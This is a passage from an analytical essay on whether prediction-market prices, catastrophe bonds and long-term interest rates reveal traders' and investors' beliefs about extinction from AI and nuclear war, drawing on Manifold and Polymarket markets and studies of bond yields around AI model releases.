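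The distortion is small for most real contracts because they settle soon. Suppose a trader puts the risk of extinction during a contract's term at 3%, mostly from AI, but at only 0.2% if China invades Taiwan, because an invasion would cut off the supply of advanced chips. If she thinks an invasion is 10% likely, she should value a contract that pays $1 if it happens at 10.3 cents instead of 10. That 0.3-cent difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in her guess about how an invasion would affect AI.

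The risk of extinction also affects the price only if traders expect extinction to come before the contract pays out. If a contract on superintelligence paid out in 2028 and the AI killed everyone in 2031, the winners would have three years to spend their money. Traders who expect that sequence have no reason to discount "yes".

Lesser catastrophes leave people alive but may change what their winnings can buy. Polymarket pays in a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. An Australian might expect his own country to come through a nuclear war fairly well but doubt that dollars would be much use to him afterwards. If he thinks such a war is 2% likely, and a dollar would be half as useful to him after it, he should pay only about 1 cent for "yes".

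### Two play-money markets on the same question

Manifold has run several markets on human extinction, including two on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Unusually, one of the two would settle as "N/A" in 2027 and return all traders' mana. In September 2024, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page about another wager, listed the ordinary market at 7% and the refund market at 12%.

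| Outcome | Buyer of "yes" | Buyer of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market, humanity survives to 2030 | loses her stake | wins |
| Refund market, humanity survives to 2027 | gets her stake back | gets her stake back |
| Either market, AI kills everyone first | can't collect | can't collect |

In the ordinary market, traders profit by betting on survival. Anyone who buys "yes" and holds it until the end loses mana to those who bet against her, however good her reasons for worrying. This should push the price below the probability the traders believe. In the refund market, nobody who holds a contract until 2027 gains or loses anything, so a worried trader can push the price up without losing mana, and a sceptic earns nothing by pushing it back down. Its price should therefore be closer to the answer the same people would give in a poll, and the five-point gap is in the expected direction.

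The comparison is only suggestive, however. Nobody assigned traders to the two markets at random, and people who wanted to publicise their fear of AI had a good reason to choose the one that would refund them. Both prices also come from a single day, and a few determined traders can move the price in a small market by several points. A proper test would give the same question to two randomly chosen groups, one under each rule. Even then, the refund market's price would not be a reliable measure of belief, because a refund lets traders exaggerate their beliefs, as well as report them honestly, without losing money.

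The long wait for a payout further complicates the comparison. At 7%, a buyer of "no" in the ordinary market paid 93 mana and would receive 100 mana after more than five years, a return of about 1.4% a year. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck notes that traders can get better annual returns elsewhere, so even betting on survival is unappealing. Traders who wanted 4% a year would not have bet against extinction for profit until the price of "yes" rose above about 19%.

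Manifold has at times reduced this obstacle by automatically giving traders interest-free loans on their bets. A trader who gets most of her stake back as a loan can use it in other markets, so a poor return over five years no longer deters her. In the ordinary market, loans should therefore encourage bets on survival and lower the price. In the refund market, they make it cheaper to take either side but don't reward anyone for being right.

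Loans also help people who expect the world to end. Someone convinced that this will happen before 2030 could borrow mana against bets that settle later, use it in other markets now, and never have to repay it if she is right. As with Caplan's prepaid bet, she would benefit from the borrowing, not from the question she bet on.

Scrooge McDuck concludes that extinction prices on Manifold "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on a list of AI markets compiled by Kendiukhov calls them "mana-weighted polls". This is slightly more exact, because a trader with more mana has more influence on the price.

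These polls can also contradict each other. Another Manifold market settled as "no" if at least one human was alive on 1 January 2030. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction by AI alone, yet one commenter noted that this market had a lower price than the one on AI. He blamed misaligned incentives and the familiar error of finding a detailed story more likely than the general event that includes it.

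In an ordinary market, traders would quickly remove such a contradiction by buying "yes" on the broader event, which is priced too low, and "no" on the narrower one. But here the "yes" bet can pay only after everyone is dead, so a trader who wants to profit should buy only "no" on extinction by AI. That does nothing to raise the price of the broader event.

The commenter found similar contradictions on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of trading. He multiplied Metaculus's figures for each step towards disaster:

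- a 24% chance of superintelligent AI within the decade
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe which kills a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%
- a 40% chance that such a collapse leads to extinction

The result was 3.6% for the decade, and he thought the true figure was higher because the steps are related. But Metaculus's direct question on extinction by 2100 stood at 1.4%. The questions in the chain don't fit together exactly, so it doesn't establish a particular probability, but the two results can't both be good estimates.

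A "yes" bet on extinction can still pay out in some scenarios. Manifold's any-cause market counted only biological humans, so it would settle as "yes" if everyone had copied their minds into computers by 2030 and no biological humans remained. The copies could then collect their mana. A trader who bought "yes" because she expected that outcome would not be expressing a fear of death.

### The price of a nuclear detonation

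Most people could still collect their winnings after a nuclear explosion, so a market on one avoids the worst of these problems. Polymarket ran such a market, "Nuclear weapon detonation by…?", until early March 2026. Its three contracts had deadlines at the end of March, June and December 2026.

The rules are available on Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades. "Yes" would win if a nuclear weapon exploded anywhere on Earth or in space, in an attack, a test or an accident. Failed detonations didn't count, and neither did dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Polymarket had used the same definition before. One of its contracts for 2025 combined a nuclear detonation with three other events, including a US–Iran nuclear deal and Donald Trump saying a racial slur.

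Few people traded the 2026 market until the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Futurism, citing figures in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that traders bet only $10,000 the day before the attack but almost $244,000 on 3 March. That day Polymarket announced on X that its market gave a 22% chance of a detonation in 2026. Critics objected that people could profit from a nuclear attack, and that officials with inside knowledge might be among them. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported on 4 March that Polymarket had deleted the post and taken down the market.

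Total trading came to more than $847,000, according to The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market after it draws nearly $850K*. The Block found at least $650,000 in an earlier copy of the page. Struct's figures for the three contracts add up to about $1.2 million, so the sources may have counted trades differently or stopped counting at different times.

| Deadline | Volume | Traders | Price in early March |
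|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $761,000 | 1,014 | about 5 cents |
| 30 June | $328,000 | 626 | 11–12 cents |
| 31 December | $139,000 | 365 | 22 cents |

The 22% that made the news came from the contract with the fewest traders and the least money. Prices were also unstable. A screenshot in The Daily Dot's article shows the June contract at 17% on the Tuesday, but its last trades on Struct were at 11 or 12 cents.

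Buying "yes" took little money in the last recorded trades in the March contract. In the largest, someone paid $135 for 2,750 "yes" contracts at 4.9 cents each, and the trader on the other side had to put up about $2,600. The other 23 trades on Struct's list were each worth less than $20. Dustin Gouker, a prediction market analyst, told the news site Decrypt that thin trading in such a market can send false signals. Polymarket argued that its markets on the Middle East gave people caught up in the attacks answers that television news and X could not.

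### How much of the 22% was about war?

Several outlets described the price as the probability of something much worse than the rules required. Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* says users predicted a 22% chance that a nuclear bomb would be "dropped". 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* calls it a bet on the possibility of nuclear war, and says Polymarket hosted it for a few hours, although it had been open for months. Polymarket's own post was closer to the rules, but few readers would have guessed from it that an underground test would count.

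Nuclear tests were a serious possibility at the time. The Arms Control Association reports that on 30 October 2025 Trump called for the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not carried out an explosive test since 1992. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), published in the month before Polymarket removed the market, argues that the risk of a return to explosive testing was at its highest in decades.

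Forecasters on Good Judgment Open had answered nearly the same question without betting on it. *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated somewhere* (2025) also counts tests, accidents and attacks, on Earth or in orbit. In mid-December 2025, the forecasters gave this a probability of 28.7%. They are members of the public, not nuclear experts, but their forecast is the best available comparison because the event is the same. It also covers a longer period than Polymarket's price. If the risk is spread evenly, 28.7% is equivalent to about 24% between 3 March and the end of 2026, almost the same as Polymarket's price.

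Other forecasts leave tests out. The table converts each of them to the same ten months, again on the assumption of an even risk.

| Source | Event | Stated probability | Equivalent for March–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, March 2026 | any detonation | 22% by end of 2026 | 22% |
| Good Judgment Open, December 2025 | any detonation | 29% by end of 2026 | 24% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | any detonation except a test | 25% before 2035 | 3% |
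| Manifold, 19 April 2026 | an attack | 5% by end of 2026 | 6% |
| Manifold, 9 May 2026 | an attack | 2% by end of 2026 | 3% |

The Metaculus figure comes from a question by randallburns (2019), *Will no non-test nuclear weapons be detonated before 2035?*, which stood at 75% for "no such detonation". The other two are prices from Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, which excludes accidents and retaliation as well as tests. They suggest that about 3 to 6 of Polymarket's 22 percentage points reflected the chance of an attack or an accident, and that the rest reflected the chance of a test. This split is rough because the forecasts come from different groups and the Metaculus figure predates the war with Iran. But it agrees with a project in which Metaculus recruited experienced forecasters to assess nuclear risk in 2022. They put a Russian test at about 7%, which they thought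 more likely than a detonation that killed anyone, and a full-scale nuclear war at 0.35%.

Experts' estimates of the worst outcomes are also far lower than 22%. In a survey published in 2024, nuclear experts gave a median probability of 5% to a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 1%. If Polymarket's price were the chance of nuclear war in 2026, such a war would be several times more likely in ten months than those experts thought a catastrophe was in about two decades.

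The price mostly reflected the chance of a nuclear test, so most of the problems described so far hardly affected it. An underground explosion in Nevada or the Russian Arctic would not change what a dollar is worth, and the wait for a payout was short. At 4% interest, with no interest paid on the position, a price of 22 cents corresponds to a probability between 19% and 23%. The agreement with Good Judgment Open suggests the price was a reasonable forecast of a nuclear explosion of any kind. But because it mostly reflected the chance of a test, it was nearly useless as a measure of how much traders feared a catastrophe.

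The March contract is harder to explain. If a 22% risk were spread evenly over ten months, only about 2% would fall before the end of March, yet "yes" cost about 5 cents. Traders may have thought the war was most dangerous in its first weeks. But long shots also tend to be overpriced, as Page and Clemen found on Intrade. The price alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What investors charge for bearing a disaster

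Prices can also exceed probabilities because people will pay for protection, as the homeowner did with her fire insurance. We can use catastrophe bonds to estimate how much investors charge for taking on hurricane and earthquake risk. An insurer sells the bond to investors, and a separate company keeps their money in safe assets. The investors earn the ordinary safe return plus a premium, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs, such as a hurricane that causes insured losses above a certain amount.

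Before the sale, a specialist firm models the risk and calculates the expected loss, which is the average share of their money that investors will lose to disasters each year. The bond's multiple is the premium divided by the expected loss. If the expected loss is 2% a year and the premium is 6%, the multiple is 3. Investors then earn an average of 4 percentage points a year above the safe return, in exchange for the risk of losing everything.

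For a bond that pays either in full or not at all, the premium corresponds to the price of a "yes" contract on the disaster. An observer who took that price for a probability would put the disaster at 6% a year when the model puts it at 2%. The earlier formula for belief and the value of money shows what would account for the gap. A dollar after the disaster must be worth about

(0.06 / 0.94) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 3.1

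times as much as a dollar in an ordinary year.

Multiples on new bonds have commonly averaged between two and four. They rise after expensive disasters, when investors have lost money and insurers urgently want cover, and fall when many investors compete for bonds. They also tend to be highest for the least likely disasters, because few investors will tie up their money for a tiny premium, however low the modelled risk. A disaster with a modelled probability of 0.5% a year might cost 3% to insure against, a multiple of six.

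Some of the gap between the premium and the expected loss may reflect what investors believe. The expected loss is only a model's estimate, and investors who suspect it is too low will want a higher premium even if they are indifferent to risk. When the premium is three times the expected loss, an observer can't tell exactly how much of the excess is payment for bearing risk and how much reflects distrust of the model. Catastrophe bonds still show that a price can be several times a good estimate of the probability.

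Money is unusually valuable to an insurer after a hurricane, which pushes the price of a bet on a hurricane in the opposite direction from the price of a bet on extinction. The price of a bet on nuclear war could be distorted either way, depending on whether the victims could still use the money to rebuild.

Dividing Polymarket's 22% by three would be wrong, though. A price includes an insurance premium only if some traders have large losses to cover, and $139,000 of trading could not have insured anyone against a nuclear attack. Bloomberg's *Iran Bets Expose Limits of Prediction Markets for Wall Street* (2026) found that small bettors dominated the largest contract in the run-up to the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, even though prediction platforms say they let investors hedge such risks.

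### Which contracts may exist?

Law and public anger determine which of these prices we can see. In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. The economist Robin Hanson helped design it. Examples on the project's website included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. In July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the plan as a scheme for betting on terrorism. The Defense Department cancelled it the next day, before it opened, so we don't know whether its prices would have been accurate.

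The United States later wrote a similar objection into law. A 2010 act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the country's prediction markets, block contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or illegal acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC regulation went further and barred exchanges from listing such contracts. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said on the eve of the attack on Iran that regulated prediction markets "are not allowed to do war markets". Polymarket could offer its nuclear contract because its international platform operates outside these rules. Futurism reports that people in the United States typically reach the platform through software that hides their location.

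The rules also affect prices in the markets that remain. Kalshi ran a contract on whether Khamenei would lose power, and people traded $54 million on it, according to Truthout. Kalshi wanted to avoid a bet that paid out on his death, so it included what it called a "death carveout". When he was killed, Kalshi settled all positions at the last traded price.

For a trader, his death was therefore much like the roll of 1 in the die example. If the last price before his death was about what she had paid, she would have got her money back. Suppose she thought he had a 10% chance of leaving office alive, a 30% chance of dying in office and a 60% chance of staying. A fair price for "yes" was then 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14 cents, although she thought he was 40% likely to lose power. Anyone who overlooked the clause and quoted the price as the chance that Iran would soon have a new leader would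 have been badly wrong.

Public pressure can lead a prediction market to remove contracts that the law doesn't cover. Polymarket ran the same nuclear question throughout 2025, and Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?* shows 6,173 traders and $3 million in volume. Polymarket removed the 2026 version only after it became popular and critics noticed it. In October 2026 it also removed a contract on whether any of seven men accused of raping a Cornell student would be charged with a felony sex crime. Cohen (2026) reports in *Polymarket removes contract allowing users to wager on fate of Cornell students* that traders had bet more than $450,000 on it by then, and notes that the CFTC bans contracts related to illegal acts on Polymarket's separate US exchange.

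Such removals make it harder to learn from prices. A contract on a disaster is most informative when many people trade it, but critics are also most likely to notice it then. The remaining prices come disproportionately from markets too small to attract complaints.

A stronger objection than distaste is that officials who can bet on a war may profit from secrets or even from their own decisions. Truthout cites a *New York Times* analysis which found that at least 16 accounts made more than $100,000 after betting on an imminent US strike on Iran the day before it happened. Insiders' bets can make a price more accurate, but bettors without inside knowledge lose money to them, and a government that fears leaks has good reason to object. In the week before the strikes, six Democratic senators led by Adam Schiff asked the CFTC to prohibit contracts tied to a person's death. In early March its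 chair, Michael Selig, said that new rules were on the way.

In *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, the philosopher Boyd (2026) objects to these contracts even when nobody cheats. Boyd thinks that even someone who bets against a nuclear war, and so isn't hoping for deaths, treats other people's lives as a way to make money. He would extend the ban to hurricanes, earthquakes, pandemics and measles cases. How much would be lost under such a ban depends on how much people learn from the prices that they can't learn elsewhere. They learned little from the nuclear contract, since Good Judgment Open had produced nearly the same number without letting anyone profit from an explosion. The objection doesn't apply to government bonds, which people trade in far larger amounts and whose prices should also be affected by a widespread belief that the world might soon end.

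## Do interest rates show what investors expect?

Someone who buys a government bond lends the government money and gets it back with interest, sometimes decades later. If she expects everyone to be dead by then, she has little reason to lend. She has almost as little reason if she expects to be enormously rich by then, because the repayment will barely improve her life. If most investors held either belief, governments would have to offer much higher interest rates to borrow.

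Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. Advanced AI might make the economy grow at an unprecedented speed, or it might kill everyone, and long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect either. Yet those rates were low at the end of 2022, when inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 1.6% a year over both ten and thirty years. They conclude that either such AI is unlikely for decades, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit.

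The market interest rate determined whether the terms of Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet were good, regardless of what either man thought about doom. Chow and colleagues ask what determines that rate.

### Impatience, extinction and growth

Their argument rests on a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who proposed measuring beliefs through bets. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is

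r = ρ + m + θg,

where

- r is the interest rate after inflation, or real interest rate
- ρ is impatience, the rate at which people care less about the future simply because it is later
- m is the extinction hazard
- θ is aversion to uneven consumption, or how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Suppose a woman lends $1 for a year. A dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar today because she is impatient, may not be alive to spend it, and will probably be a little richer and need it less. She lends only if the interest makes up for all of this. If nobody fears extinction, the real interest rate is ρ, which measures impatience, plus the growth rate multiplied by θ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real rate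 is 3%. With growth of 30% a year, it is 31%.

If the probability of extinction over T years is p, the yearly hazard is −ln(1 − p) / T. A 10% chance over ten years therefore means a hazard of about 1.05% a year, and a 50% chance means about 6.9%. The table shows how much each belief would add to the ten-year real rate if every investor shared it.

| Belief about the next ten years | Addition to the ten-year rate |
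|---|---|
| 1% chance of extinction | 0.1 points |
| 10% chance of extinction | 1.05 points |
| 50% chance of extinction | 6.9 points |
| 10% chance that growth jumps at once from 2% to 30% | 1.0 points |
| 50% chance that growth jumps at once from 2% to 30% | 6.3 points |
| Certainty that growth jumps at once from 2% to 30% | 28 points |

The prospect of explosive growth raises interest rates dramatically only when investors are nearly certain of it. The price of a bond depends on the average value of its repayment across all the futures an investor considers possible. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about sixteen times richer than after ten years of 2% growth, and a dollar would be worth only about 6% as much to them. Repayment would then be worth almost as little to lenders as if they had died before receiving it, so a 50% chance of explosive growth raises interest rates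 nearly as much as a 50% chance of extinction.

### How strong must a belief be to show?

The thirty-year real rate in the United States rose by two percentage points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues considered inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy much more plausible causes than a change in investors' views about AI. If a rate can move by two points in a year for such reasons, nobody could pick out the one point that a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add. Even if every investor agreed with Hubinger, who puts that chance at more than 10%, bond yields might not show it.

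A rise of three points would be harder to overlook, and it corresponds to a 26% chance of extinction within ten years. A rise of seven points would be unmistakable, since real rates in the post's data never exceeded 5%.

The believers must also own most of the money. The market rate roughly reflects investors' average belief, weighted by wealth. Suppose that investors with a tenth of all wealth think extinction within ten years is 50% likely, while the rest give it no chance. The weighted average is 5%, which adds only about half a percentage point to the rate.

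The post tests beliefs about AI with a more detailed version of the formula. It uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that the yearly probability of transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution) rises from 2% to 4%. It assumes that such AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the thirty-year rate |
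|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues infer that investors did not expect transformative AI as early as Cotra did, and thought it very unlikely within ten years. The inference is strong for the bottom rows but weak for the top ones. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a thirty-year rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the actual rate. An error that large could hide the effect of investors giving transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043.

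In the model, a high interest rate also would not be enough to tell whether investors expected AI to go well or to kill everyone. If the chance that AI kills everyone rises from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Share prices don't help much either. Rapid growth would raise both companies' future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so shares could fall even if AI went well.

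### Do rates really follow expected growth?

The post compares yields on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten to twenty years. Faster growth generally followed higher real rates. But these bonds are fairly new, and the periods overlap heavily. The US series begins in 1999, so up to 2022 it contains only one non-overlapping twenty-year period. Populations also aged during these years, which may have lowered both growth and interest rates.

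A later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. This is a better test because the theory concerns expected growth, not the growth that later occurs. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. That implies a θ of about 0.5, so growth of 30% would add 15 points to real rates instead of 30.

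However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the year-to-year changes in real rates. The data also contain only ordinary changes in growth, and nobody knows whether the relationship would hold at 30% growth. According to the paper's abstract, higher growth expectations cause higher rates, but in the November 2023 version, the section meant to show this with news about patents contains only a one-sentence introduction and the words "In progress".

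### Fear of death and fear of nuclear war

No comparable data exist for extinction, because nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

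These changes are larger than the modest ones people reportedly make after a fatal diagnosis late in life, perhaps because a young person has more plans left to change. They support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they don't show that interest rates would rise, since one person's decision to save less has no noticeable effect on the market.

The Cold War is a closer parallel, because millions of people feared the same event. The economist Joel Slemrod, sometimes with the political scientist Bruce Russett, compared fear of nuclear war with saving, using a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, the US private saving rate during the Cold War, and national saving rates in 19 rich countries in the 1980s.

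Chow and colleagues describe the results differently in their post and their paper. In the post, they say that people who thought nuclear conflict more likely saved less. In the paper, they report the same negative relationship across the 19 countries but say that, in the American data, more fear went with more saving. The post is probably right, since Russett and Slemrod called their 1993 article on the survey *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Either way, these are only correlations, and 19 countries are too few to rule out the many other things that affect how much a country saves.

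Share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are also hard to interpret. One study found that companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba lost more value. Another concluded from share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. But an investor who expected a full-scale war had little reason to sell, because the cash might have been as useless as the shares.

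### What happened to yields when AI companies released new models?

If investors care about transformative AI, news about AI should move bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), using major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

Long-term yields fell around these release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds showed the pattern.

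To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis thousands of times with randomly chosen dates. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that chance would produce a result this large about 4% of the time for windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time for windows of 30 days. The 30-day result is not convincing on its own.

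They then divided the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved around each date. Yields fell clearly around the 17 dates when the forecast moved closer to the present, and changed little around the other 13, when it moved further away.

Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that yields should rise if a release makes investors think that doom or enormous wealth is closer, but yields fell. Under a simple model with one typical investor, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (doom or a world without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points.

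That total is hard to believe. A yearly chance can fall by 2.9 points only if it started at 2.9% or more, which is at least about 26% over ten years. Investors would have had to believe this in late 2022, when real yields were lower than impatience and ordinary growth alone would predict.

Andrews and Farboodi directly test whether changing fears of extinction could be the whole explanation. After an extinction, an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond would be equally worthless, so a change in the chance of extinction should change both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. The same holds for the chance of a world so rich that money no longer matters. But the ratio changed for bonds with nine or more years to run, so other expectations must have changed as well, perhaps about inflation.

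They discuss several explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields even though investors expect more growth:

- The gains may go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and therefore save more.
- Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, more money goes into bonds.
- Faster growth would help the US government to repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour an explanation of this kind. However, the price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around the releases.

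The pattern may depend on which models a study counts. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) looked at 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models but rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones, and the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so yields may not be responding to how powerful AI is becoming. He also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved around releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back.

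Both studies have few events, and the windows around them overlap heavily. Sixteen of Andrews and Farboodi's dates fall in 2025, so with 30-day windows, a typical trading day that year fell in nearly four windows at once. Their method separates the events' effects by assuming that they add up. The results are reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't suggest that new models made investors more afraid of extinction.

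### Could investors hold the belief without moving yields?

The most popular objection in the comments on Chow and colleagues' post was that prices can only reflect what traders have thought about. The commenter who raised it doubted that traders had assigned any probability to transformative AI, and thought that the rare exceptions controlled far too little money to affect prices. Others replied that AI was already famous and that traders have a strong incentive to look for risks their rivals have missed. One wrote that many people at the trading firm Jane Street read the forums where people discuss these risks. Another answered that nobody at the firm makes bets on interest rates that may take years to pay off.

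The commenters also argued about how quickly markets reacted to Covid. A forum post warned about the new virus on 26 January 2020, but US share prices did not start to crash until 20 February. Defenders of the market noted that 21 February was the first day at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. At worst, investors reacted a few weeks late to a familiar kind of danger with daily case counts. They may react much more slowly to a danger that has never occurred and can't be counted.

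Anyone who thinks investors are too complacent can bet that yields will rise. When yields rise, the prices of existing bonds fall, and long-term bonds fall the most. A three-point rise would cut the price of a twenty-year inflation-protected bond that had yielded 1.6% by about 44%. Chow and colleagues estimate that such a rise in long-term yields would change the value of US government debt by about $1 trillion, and they doubt that skilled investors would overlook so much money. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he bet against thirty-year government bonds.

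Like Cowen's puts, the bet pays only if other investors come to agree while money is still useful. A trader who is right about AI in 2045 may first lose money and clients for twenty years. The post's answer, much like Cowen's, is that a disaster would have to be very sudden for investors never to notice it coming.

Many large bondholders are also not trying to forecast anything. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-protected bond at a yield of −2.4%. An investor who buys at that yield and holds the bond for fifty years gets back about 30% of the purchasing power she paid. That yield is hard to read as a considered forecast of the British economy in 2071. Pension funds that have promised inflation-protected pensions probably bought such bonds because they needed a matching income, whatever the price. When buyers like these dominate a market, its yields are weaker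 evidence of what investors expect.

Low yields are therefore good evidence that the people who control most of the world's money do not act as if doom or explosive growth were likely within ten years, but much weaker evidence that they have considered these outcomes and judged them unlikely.

### Would frightened people save less?

Someone who fears extinction might save more in case she survives. The formula already accounts for this, since it reduces the value of savings only by the chance that nobody will be alive to use them. But it leaves out disasters that people survive.

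Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a 20% chance of a lesser disaster that halves everyone's spending, after which governments still repay their debts. They expect no other change in spending. With θ at 1, a dollar would be worth twice as much after the lesser disaster and nothing after extinction. The average value of a dollar repaid in ten years is then 10% × 0 + 20% × 2 + 70% × 1 = 1.1, compared with 1 if investors expected no disaster. The ten-year rate would fall by about one percentage point, and an observer who relied on the Ramsey rule would conclude that these investors had no fear, although they are far more frightened than most people.

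A pessimist may also save money to spend later on reducing the risk, for instance on safety research once it is clearer what would help. Other pessimists spend at once, as Colbourn did when he directed the proceeds of his bet to a campaign. The effect on interest rates depends on which group controls more money.

Fear of economic stagnation lowers rates too, because people save more if they doubt they will become richer. Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance that growth stops for good by 2053. With Cotra's forecast, the prospect of AI still raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 points, so stagnation weakens their argument but doesn't overturn it.

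The prediction that faster growth would raise interest rates is less certain than the one about extinction. In January 2025 Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quoted Nicholas Decker, who argues that economic growth gives people new things to buy as well as more of what they already buy. If AI leads to a drug that adds twenty healthy years to a person's life, a dollar might be worth more in 2040 than it is today, even to someone much richer. People would then save for the drug, and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept only that new goods could keep faster growth from raising rates. Neither claim applies to extinction, because there would be no new goods to buy afterwards.

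Saving could also rise if people think their wealth will decide how much of the AI economy they control. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives, and each household receives a share of the AI's earnings proportional to the capital it owns at that moment. Every household saves more to get ahead of the others, but because they all do, none gains an advantage.

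In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% even though households save heavily, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who controls AI. Only productive capital, not bonds, counts towards a household's share of that control. A household that lends money gives up part of its future share, so it demands a high rate in return. If the model is right, low yields are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon.

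Maresca has since reached the opposite result with different assumptions. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes an economy where AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. This resembles the first of Andrews and Farboodi's explanations, in which the people who buy safe bonds don't gain from AI. Chow and colleagues had argued that the rich should determine interest rates because they have the most money. Their argument holds only if the people AI enriches also decide how many safe bonds to buy.

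### How to read a change in yields

Halperin discusses why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth are not yet showing up in interest rates in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast episode recorded at the end of March. Anyone who compares later yields with the 1.6% of December 2022 should first consider ordinary causes. Yields can rise because a government borrows more, a central bank tightens policy, or investors want more compensation for locking up their money. They can fall because an ageing population saves more or nervous investors look for safety.

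Even if AI did cause a rise in interest rates, the reason might not be that investors expect extinction or enormous wealth. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with governments for the same savings, which raises rates even if everyone expects AI to be merely profitable.

Comparing ten-year and thirty-year yields can also help distinguish fear of extinction from worries about government debt. If investors think extinction is 50% likely within ten years but that humanity will be safe if it survives that long, the ten-year yield should rise by about 7 percentage points. The thirty-year yield should rise by only a third as much, because the same risk is spread over three times as many years. Worries about government debt usually raise the longest yields most. A ten-year yield several percentage points above the thirty-year yield would therefore be consistent with fear of near-term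 extinction, although a central bank fighting inflation can produce a smaller gap in the same direction.

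## Can other bets and scoring rules stand in for a bet on extinction?

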